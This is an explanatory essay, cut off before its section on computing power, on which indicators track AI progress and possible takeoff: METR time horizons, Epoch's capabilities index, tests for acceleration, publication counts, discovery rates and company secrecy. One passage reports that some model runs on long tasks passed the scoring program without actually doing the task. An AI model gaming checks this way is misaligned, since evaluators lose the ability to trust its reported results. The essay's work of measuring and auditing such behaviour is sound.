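# Which observable indicators best track AI progress and takeoff: publications, deployment or compute

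## What is being tracked, and how is AI capability measured directly?

Indicators of AI progress are measurements from which people infer how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest systems, and their staff can use new models before anyone else. Governments, investors and outside researchers have to judge progress from published papers, the chips companies buy, the products they sell and their models' test scores. These indicators matter most to people who worry about takeoff, a period in which AI progress becomes much faster than before, usually because AI helps to build better AI. Preparing for takeoff requires noticing it early, but there is no agreement on which indicator to watch.

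Capability means what an AI system can do when someone tests it or uses it well, even if only its maker has access to it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time.

### From money and chips to economic output

AI capability comes out of a chain of activities. Investors fund a company, which spends much of the money on chips and data centres. Its researchers use some of that computing power to try out ideas and some to train a model, which means adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well. The company first uses the finished model internally to write code and help run experiments, and later releases it. Customers adopt it, slowly or quickly, and if enough of them get useful work out of it, the gain eventually appears in productivity and national income.

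| Stage | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|
| Money and chips | Investment, share prices, chip sales, data centres, estimates of the computing power behind each model |
| Research | Papers and announced discoveries |
| Trained model | Test scores, if someone outside can run the test |
| Internal use | Company statements, securities filings, the occasional outside audit |
| Release | Product launches and their dates |
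| Diffusion | Revenue, surveys of use at work |
| Economic output | Productivity and growth statistics |

Discoveries made by AI systems are hard to place in the table. When an AI system proves a theorem, the result appears as a research paper, but it is evidence about a model that already exists.

Measures near the top of the table tend to be leading indicators of capability, but they measure inputs, which a company can waste. Measures near the bottom lag capability, and they depend on prices, regulation and office habits as well as on what the models can do. The chain also loops back, since a model in internal use speeds up the research that produces its successor. If takeoff happens, it starts in that loop, between a model's training and its release, where outsiders see least.

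### Level, rate of change and takeoff

People discussing AI progress often conflate the level of capability, its rate of change and the onset of takeoff. The level is what the best systems can do on a given date. A hospital deciding whether to let a model read scans needs to know the level but not the trend. Forecasters need the rate of change, which is how much the level rises in a year. Takeoff begins when the rate climbs well above its past values and stays there or keeps climbing. Most definitions also specify that the cause is AI doing AI research.

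A record test score is evidence of the level of AI capability, yet commentators regularly cite such scores as proof that progress is speeding up. Progress can also speed up without any contribution from AI, through a burst of spending or a new training method. Anthropic's safety policy therefore treats the rate of progress and its cause as separate conditions. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must plausibly explain the speed-up, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

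The three questions also differ in the data they require. Estimating a level takes one good measurement. Estimating a rate takes two, far enough apart for the difference to exceed the error in each. Detecting a change of rate takes at least three, and the errors accumulate. A measure that is adequate for ranking this year's models may therefore be nearly useless for detecting takeoff within a few months of its start.

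### Four tests for an indicator

Indicators differ in how closely they follow capability, how early they move, and how much of the field they cover. Spending on chips rises when companies buy more of them, but also when chip prices rise, which has nothing to do with better models. Growth statistics could in principle settle many arguments about AI, but only years after the answers are needed. A securities filing covers only one company, and a benchmark of programming tasks covers only one kind of work.

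Indicators also differ in how easily someone can hide or distort them. A data centre is hard to hide, but a developer can easily keep a research result private, and even an invited auditor may be unable to report what it saw. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that the auditors had found most informative. Developers can also distort an indicator without intending to mislead. Once a test becomes famous, they train towards it, and scores rise faster than the general ability the test is meant to measure.

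No indicator passes all four tests. Those that measure capability more closely are usually delayed or narrow in coverage, and this is also true of the two yardsticks people use to judge the rest.

### The time horizon

One of these measures comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) relies on the pattern that the longer a skilled person needs for a task, the less likely a model is to complete it. Models at the time seemed to know enough for most single steps but to fail when they had to string many together, so task length was a reasonable proxy for difficulty.

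A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The 80% horizon requires a higher success rate and is therefore shorter. Both horizons measure human working time, not the model's. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

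To get the human times, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. A model then gets the same instructions and about the same tools, and tries each task six times while a program marks the result as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original version as

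ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t)

where t is the human time for a task and p is the chance that the model succeeds at it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for a more able model, and β sets how fast the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The horizon is whatever value of t makes p equal to one half.

Two published points are enough to recover the whole curve for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The natural log of the odds of success is 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%, where the odds are four to one. Going from 137 minutes down to 25 means halving the task length about 2.45 times, so β is 1.39 divided by 2.45, or roughly 0.57. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by e to the power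 of minus 0.57, which is also about 0.57. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed at about 66% of one-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks, and it would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need a large number of tasks that short, with reliable human times for each.

The curve averages over tasks, so it hides how much a model's reliability varies from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian saw the same pattern in METR's public data on 26 models and 228 tasks. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a given task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A model with a 50% horizon of two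 hours can therefore do some two-hour tasks dependably and others not at all, rather than having an even chance on each, and the horizon doesn't show which tasks it can do.

Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. METR typically had about four human attempts at a task, and for 29% of tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. These results support the growth rate much more than the horizon lengths, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor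 doesn't change the slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

METR (2026), in its notes on the enlarged task suite Time Horizon 1.1, reports that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a faster doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with an uncertainty range of 104 to 158. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 and the faster one by about seven. The method does not force such growth. Nguyen and Fithian, who do not dispute the exponential pattern, point out that release dates play no part in fitting the curves.

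People dispute how closely the tasks resemble real work. METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end. It describes them as much "cleaner" than real jobs, which involve other people, half-remembered conversations and goals that no program can score. A model should therefore be compared with a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judged their output as a whole instead of relying only on the automatic check. Outside software, the link between task length and difficulty can fail altogether. Nguyen and Fithian cite work in which human time predicted AI success poorly, both on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

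A fitted curve locates the 50% point well when the model succeeds at many tasks and fails at many. As models improve, they fail only a few very long tasks, and those few determine where the curve crosses 50%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a central estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is more than a twelvefold range, or over a year of progress at the post-2023 doubling time, so the measurement could not distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model a year ahead of or behind it within the range. The estimate was still useful for checking a forecast. In January 2026, when the best model stood at about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative.

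In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It did not update the chart again until November. The chart already had gaps in May, when GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no published time horizon, and METR says its reporting is not a complete record of the most capable models. Each evaluation takes at least a week or two, partly because reviewers have to look for runs in which the model passed the scoring program without doing the task. According to Metavert, such runs make up at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

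### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It combines results from many benchmarks, and is meant to get around the problem of saturation. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. Any single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models score almost nothing and strong ones almost everything, and at either end it cannot separate two models of quite different ability. The ECI puts the results on one scale, so that models from different years can be compared even if they were never run on the same test.

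Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the statistics behind it. Each model gets one number for ability. Each benchmark gets one number for difficulty and another, its slope, for how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score depends on the gap between ability and difficulty and follows an S-shaped curve: near the floor when the model is far too weak, near 100% when it is far too strong, and steep in between. In the common form of such models, the score is

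1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

with C for ability, D for difficulty and a for slope.

To see how benchmarks are joined, suppose two of them have a slope of one, and the easier one has a difficulty of zero. An older model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which the formula converts into an ability of 2. The same model scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3, one unit above the model's ability. A newer model, run only on the hard benchmark, scores 73%, which gives it an ability of 4. The two models can be compared on the same scale because the older one took both benchmarks. On the easy benchmark, the newer model would have scored about 98%, only ten points more than the older one, and someone looking at that benchmark alone might have concluded that progress was stalling. Ho and colleagues built their scale from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, estimating all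 the abilities, difficulties and slopes together.

The method takes little effort because it reuses existing scores, and it is useful for detecting takeoff because it produces a long series. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method reliably detected the change within two to three months. Detection would be harder in practice because a real acceleration might build gradually, unlike the single sharp break in the simulation. The two to three months also begin only when scores for the new models become available, which for outsiders means after release.

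The index also inherits the flaws of its component benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without making it better at anything else, few benchmarks capture messy work, and scores depend on how the tester sets the model up. Ho and colleagues concede that reducing ability to one number simplifies it further. The units also have no meaning outside the index, so an ECI of 150 is harder to interpret than a two-hour time horizon, which makes sense even to someone who has never heard of METR. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the basic trade-off between the two measures: METR ties ability to something familiar but is limited to tasks that people have timed, while Epoch can include almost any benchmark but produces a number that is hard to interpret.

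### Whether progress has accelerated

Two long data series make it possible to check whether progress has sped up, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful public attempt. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks using the same kind of formula as above, and WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

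Epoch fitted eight curves to each series. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress. The second used two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The third was a line that could break once. The other five all bend upwards, ranging from a slight logarithmic bend through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential to a hyperbola, which represents a singularity because it reaches infinity on a finite date.

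Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. A close fit to past data proves little, since a flexible curve will always fit it more closely than a stiff one. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of a series (for the ECI, the data up to June 2024), measured its error on the later points, then added one observation and repeated the process to the end of the series. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off, a window Epoch had picked in advance. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress, and checked whether dropping a single point changed which curve predicted best.

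On three of the four measures, constant progress was not the best fit. The best predictions overall came from using separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests two possible reasons. Companies have not been training models to work within the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools, and the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to show a break reliably.

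Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. That is a gain of 20 points in under 14 months, or about 18 a year, though two models give only a crude estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, describes ECI progress as roughly twice as fast since early 2024 as before, which would put the earlier pace at around nine points a year.

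This is weaker evidence of takeoff than the word "acceleration" suggests. Two straight lines, the second steeper, are what a change in method would produce if companies found a better way to train models and then made steady progress at the faster rate. If AI were improving AI in a feedback loop, the curve would keep bending upwards. Epoch could not rule that out, because on each individual measure some upward-bending curves did about as well as the two lines. The test also ends in spring 2026, too early to catch anything that began over the summer. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can therefore train by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each correct result. Epoch doubts that the speed-up extends as far to work that is harder to check.

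### The problem of scale

A more basic objection applies to any claim like "progress has doubled". Such claims assume a scale on which each step is an equal improvement, as each degree Celsius is an equal amount of warming. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, and that any plot could therefore exaggerate some differences in true capability and understate others.

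Suppose that the best horizon doubles at equal intervals, from one hour to two, then four, then eight. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, since the gains are one, two and four, but steady if measured in doublings. Both descriptions are correct and fit the data equally well. The ECI relies on a similar but less visible assumption. Models of this kind treat a rise from a 50% to a 73% chance of passing a test as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis sees no reason to believe that such gains are equal in reality, and compares the index to IQ, where the 15 points from 85 to 100 need not be the same increment of intelligence as the 15 from 115 to 130.

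Nguyen and Fithian found an example in METR's own data. METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, whereas they let the relation between human time and difficulty take whatever rising shape the results supported. METR's assumption held up over most of the range, but the curve was almost flat between about two and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for models than tasks of a few minutes. A model whose horizon rose from three minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours, although the chart shows both as the same tenfold rise. Their curves also predicted success on tasks not used to fit them better than METR's did, with most of the gain on models of the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons fell in the flat stretch.

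The problem seems to have little effect on the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability scores from their own model instead of human time, rescaled them to fit the chart, and got a result almost identical to METR's. The chart may therefore be a sound record of ability as this family of models defines it, although its label is slightly wrong. Lewis's objection still applies, because ability scores rest on the same convention about equal steps in odds. The upward turn in both the ECI and the time horizon in 2024 does little to answer it, because the two share many of the same kinds of tasks. Lewis suggests that the shared bend could be an artefact of measurement.

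Despite this objection, rankings stay the same however the scale is stretched, and so do statements about particular thresholds, such as the date on which a model first completed a specified job. A claim that progress is twice as fast as last year needs a further assumption. One alternative is to compare how long a single gain in capability took with AI's help and how long it would have taken without it. This does not require equal steps on the scale, but the time without AI cannot be observed and has to be estimated. Researchers also use effective compute, the computing power behind a model multiplied by the gain from better methods, which at least has countable units.

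### The yardsticks in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced its exhausted task suite with one containing far longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents the results and warns that measurement is becoming more difficult as models improve. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks models can complete is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

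This looks faster than the 129-day doubling time since 2023, and certainly faster than the original seven months. (Press accounts of the update credit the first chart with a four-month doubling, but METR's own figure for 2019 to 2025 was seven.) It should be treated with some caution as a measure of acceleration, since the tasks have changed and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Few people can be hired for repeated week-long attempts at a test problem. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that there is no prior reason to expect the neat relation between length and difficulty, which held for tasks of up to about 30 hours, to continue for longer ones. If week-long tasks are barely harder for models than day-long ones, horizons will rise sharply with little change in ability, as they did between two and 30 minutes.

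METR also used the update to address the complaint about tidy tasks, adding work that requires the kind of judgement AI would need to take over AI research. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR to use, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. That bar is evidently some way below the standard a design would have to meet for METR to adopt it.

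Nobody can yet plot a trend from results like these, because there are few judgement tasks and humans have to grade them in words rather than numbers. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. This gap matters for tracking takeoff because a system that completes every well-specified task but picks poor research directions would speed up research far less than its time horizon implies. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, was unsurprised that models fell short on them, and thought much more work was needed. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did less well on jobs its own employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the difference at more than thirtyfold.

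## What do published papers and public discoveries reveal?

The time horizon and the ECI both describe finished models. The research behind a model comes earlier, and some of it is published in papers with dates and authors' names that anyone can check later. Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in June 2017, more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An indicator based on research could therefore show progress well before products do, provided that companies publish their important ideas and someone can identify them.

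### Counting papers

The simplest indicator is the number of papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of AI statistics, counts roughly 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. The total grew almost 9% a year on average, but only 6.3% in 2024, when the ECI began to climb about twice as fast as before. The figures cover English-language computer-science publications in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, that a program classified as AI from their titles and abstracts. They include journal articles, conference papers, preprints, books and dissertations, and an incremental paper on crop diseases counts as much as the paper that introduced the transformer. The 2026 edition's data stop at 2024, so the count arrives too late to give the early warning that papers are supposed to offer.

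A narrower count gives a very different growth rate. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, or about 26% growth a year (one of the five did not meet in 2014, which exaggerates the rise a little). Both counts mostly reflect how many people do AI research and how much they are rewarded for publishing, and few of these people build frontier models. Universities produced 68% of the 2024 AI publications whose affiliations Stanford HAI could identify, and companies produced 11.5%. But companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025.

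### METR's study of discovery rates

Counting results makes more sense. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published by METR in August 2026, plotted every series of public discoveries METR could find and looked for changes in slope. METR took January 2026 as the date when an effect of AI might become visible. A discovery could be any advance in public knowledge, from a theorem to a faster version of an existing program. METR counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, so the series would also include discoveries by researchers who worked faster with AI and never mentioned it. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

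Discoveries of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, accelerated most sharply. METR's counts for four makers of widely used software are below, with the 2026 figures scaled up to a full year.

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly pace relative to 2025 | Marked as AI-related in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times | 15 |
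| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox (browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times | 26 |

AI accounts for most of the increase at cURL and OpenSSL, but only a small part of the credited finds at Firefox and Microsoft. Either many people there used AI without saying so, or fear of AI-assisted attackers made them search harder by ordinary means. The additional flaws also seem to matter less on average. At cURL, 12 of the 15 AI-marked flaws were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 10% more exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while newly disclosed ones rose by 45%. Attackers can take months or years to use a flaw, so that gap may still close.

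Mathematics probably sped up too, though METR found this harder to establish. The main preprint server received an average of 368 submissions a month in 2025 in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Monthly submissions then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. METR did not treat this increase as a measure of discoveries, since AI can help people write more papers without having more ideas.

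Lists of open problems are better in this respect, because mathematicians chose the problems before anyone knew who would solve them. AI had helped with three entries by August. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to it. The other two came from Ben Green's list of 100 problems, and one of them was only half solved. Mathematicians had resolved just under two of Green's problems a year from 2019 to 2025, so even a real speed-up would produce only a handful of extra solutions. Solutions to problems on the far longer list of those posed by Paul Erdős rose in 2024 and again in 2026. METR could not explain the first rise. It also had to guess solution dates from the years of cited papers, a method that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, warns against.

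METR examined seven data series on algorithms and found no clear change in any of them. In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. AI had made five contributions, which together accounted for a small share of the improvement. Progress had become steadier since September 2025, possibly because contestants were using AI without reporting it. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the time to train an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset by about 23%, from a record of 2.59 seconds, but people had made gains of that size before. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no recent upturn. Its developers have credited a language model in only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

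The algorithm series are the most important of the three groups for detecting takeoff, because better training methods are one of the main ways AI could speed up its own development. METR called the result "somewhat of a puzzle", given how many people had reported using AI to optimise programs.

### Why discovery sped up unevenly

METR offered four possible explanations. People may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone announced up to $100 million of free model use for finding and fixing them. If so, progress on algorithms might speed up as soon as someone paid for a comparable effort. Language models may also find some kinds of discovery harder than others, either because companies have trained them less for it or because of the work itself. A large program can contain hundreds of undiscovered flaws, while a new nanoGPT record has to beat everything that earlier contestants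 tried.

Data quality could also matter, because missing or wrong dates tend to flatten a curve. For algorithms, this seems the weakest of the four explanations. A third party tests every version of Stockfish in 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine. That data is far better than anything METR had for mathematics, where it did see an acceleration.

The remaining explanation is that companies keep their algorithmic gains confidential. They have a strong motive, since rivals could save money by copying a cheaper way to train models. Companies mention some gains briefly in announcements. In May 2025, Google DeepMind disclosed that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and refine programs, had made an important calculation 23% faster and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. OpenAI credited its model GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to make text generation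 over 15% more efficient. No contest or public table of records includes gains like these. Anthropic has also limited how far Claude Fable 5 will help with frontier model development, so outsiders who try to improve training methods may get less help from the public model than the company's own researchers get internally.

Confidentiality can't fully explain the flat curves, though. AI companies have little reason to hide a stronger chess program, or better solutions to the public optimisation problems that METR also tracked, and those series were flat too. Public data cannot show whether the curves for training methods are flat because companies are hiding an acceleration or because there is none.

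### The matrix-multiplication record

One of METR's seven flat series became obsolete within two months. It tracked the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ arithmetic operations, and ω is the lowest power of n that any method can achieve for very large matrices. Volker Strassen lowered the known upper bound to 2.81 in 1969. It had fallen to 2.3755 by 1990, but mathematicians lowered it by only about 0.004 over the next three and a half decades. METR's report that people had proved every step and that there was no sign of acceleration was fair at the time.

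Within days, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the record bound again, from 2.371339 to 2.371177, in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. About 60% of the gain came from their own optimisation method and the rest from AlphaEvolve's improvements to it. AI had now contributed to the record, but the step was smaller than either of the previous two, so anyone looking for a change in slope would still have found none.

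Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that in late September OpenAI reported an upper bound below 2.258 on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. On 2 October it released a proof, written by an unreleased model, that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Together the two results lowered the bound by about 28 times as much as all the earlier progress since 1990. Four days later Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, presented a bound of 2.37115924 as an improvement, with a table of records that did not include OpenAI's. Other researchers had noticed OpenAI's proof. Rafael Pass found an independent one, several others extended the result, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, explained it to specialists before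 the end of the month. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that ω is also at least 9/4, so the bound cannot fall any further. Maier reports that OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

METR's list of Millennium Prize Problems is also out of date. It showed six of the seven as open, including the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic announced on 20 November that Claude had proved it. Problems like these go from unsolved to solved all at once, so years without change are very weak evidence about whether one will be solved in the next month. Large collections such as vulnerability databases give a better measure of rates, because they average over many small events.

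Publication dates also become less useful when companies release discoveries in bulk. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts at once on 6 October, according to 凤凰网's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), nearly as many as the whole field of combinatorics submitted in July. All 722 have the same release date, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model produced them over a week or half a year. Published discoveries can also go unnoticed. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the November paper on matrix multiplication contained a second major result, about the size of circuits needed to check whether all the items in a list are different. Nobody at OpenAI noticed it until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

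### What companies withhold

Companies have published much more about their models' mathematics than about how they built the models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and the mixture of texts it was trained on. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing competition and safety. This has become normal for the most advanced models. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. They don't report training compute either, but outsiders can estimate it. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code.

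Google DeepMind, which built much of its reputation on published research, has also changed its policy. It now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and vets them more strictly, according to Slashdot's summary of an April 2025 report in the *Financial Times*. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one of its researchers told the newspaper. Not everything withheld is a breakthrough, since Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

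Even outside evaluators may have to negotiate over what they can make public. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

Bibliometric studies, which count papers and citations, mostly show industry's share of AI papers falling. By Stanford HAI's count, companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, although recent rankings can change as citations accumulate. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) traced funding through the acknowledgements in papers at ten conferences and found that the industry-funded share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. They suggest that large companies may be moving to their own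 channels. Coakley and colleagues also found that the share of papers with an industry author has declined since peaking between 2018 and 2021.

A fall in companies' share of papers is weak evidence of secrecy by itself, because their share also falls whenever universities publish more. Coakley and colleagues also found that the proportion of papers sharing both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and that papers with industry authors have documented their methods at least as well as academic ones since 2018. One explanation they offer is that companies now publish mainly what no longer gives them an advantage. If so, someone who reads only conference papers would conclude that AI research is becoming more open, even as companies stop publishing the work that matters most for frontier models.

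许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, summarises a preprint by the metascientist John Ioannidis and his team on all 317 AI companies that had been valued at over a billion dollars while private. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, and the 317 companies together accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers in 2025. OpenAI received almost 40% of all the citations in the sample, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, objected that startups publish through blog posts and technical reports, which Ioannidis did not count. This is a good objection to the totals, but a weaker one for the frontier companies, because their technical reports no longer give the details of training.

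### Whether secrets last

Some people doubt that this secrecy matters for long. Researchers take what they know with them when they change companies, and California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI staff, for example, founded Anthropic. Releasing a product also shows that something is possible, which is often the most valuable part of a secret. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and explained little about its training. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of a method that gave similar results, along with the weights (the trained parameters) of its model, R1.

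On this view, publications are a delayed but usable indicator. If every important idea becomes public within a year, a historian could reconstruct the pace of research quite well from papers alone.

This works better for large ideas than for the many small improvements that make up much of algorithmic progress. Nobody outside a company can copy a hundred adjustments to its training process just from knowing that the model is good. Staff who change jobs also carry ideas from one secretive company to another, so rivals may learn a method long before it is published. The delay matters more during takeoff. A four-month lag is a minor problem when progress is steady, but if AI systems were producing several years' worth of improvements in one year, the published record would be more than a year of ordinary progress behind. The R1 example also depends on OpenAI having released a product for others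 to imitate. Rivals have much less to go on when a method is used only internally.

### What silence can reveal

The absence of papers can be evidence. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without an outside trigger, and the American journal *Physical Review* published their short report. In early 1942 Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. It was unlikely that they had all lost interest in such an exciting subject, so he concluded that the work had become secret and that the United States was trying to build a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

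Flyorov was right that American physicists were withholding fission papers. They had begun in 1940 at the urging of Leo Szilard, who feared that Germany would use them. Flyorov's inference was sound because he knew who had been working on fission and how often they published, and several groups had stopped publishing at about the same time. How much his letter influenced Stalin is less clear, because Soviet spies had been sending reports on British bomb research since 1941.

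Outsiders could not tell from publications that GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, had discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without having agreed on a key beforehand. James Ellis described the idea there in 1970, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ's cryptographers had never published openly, so their silence in those years gave no sign of a discovery. The idea became public because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman came up with it independently and published it in 1976. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman presented a system that was essentially Cocks's. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own work until 1997.

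Frontier AI companies are somewhere in between. Many of their researchers used to publish, so a sudden stop would be noticeable, but the companies began to restrict publication for commercial reasons. An observer who treated every withheld paper as a sign of a breakthrough would have been reporting breakthroughs since 2023. A more telling sign would be if researchers at several companies stopped publishing on one narrow subject within a few months of each other but kept publishing on everything else. That would suggest which method the companies thought valuable, though not how well it worked. This pattern will also become harder to detect as researchers publish less overall.

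## What do trends in computing power reveal?

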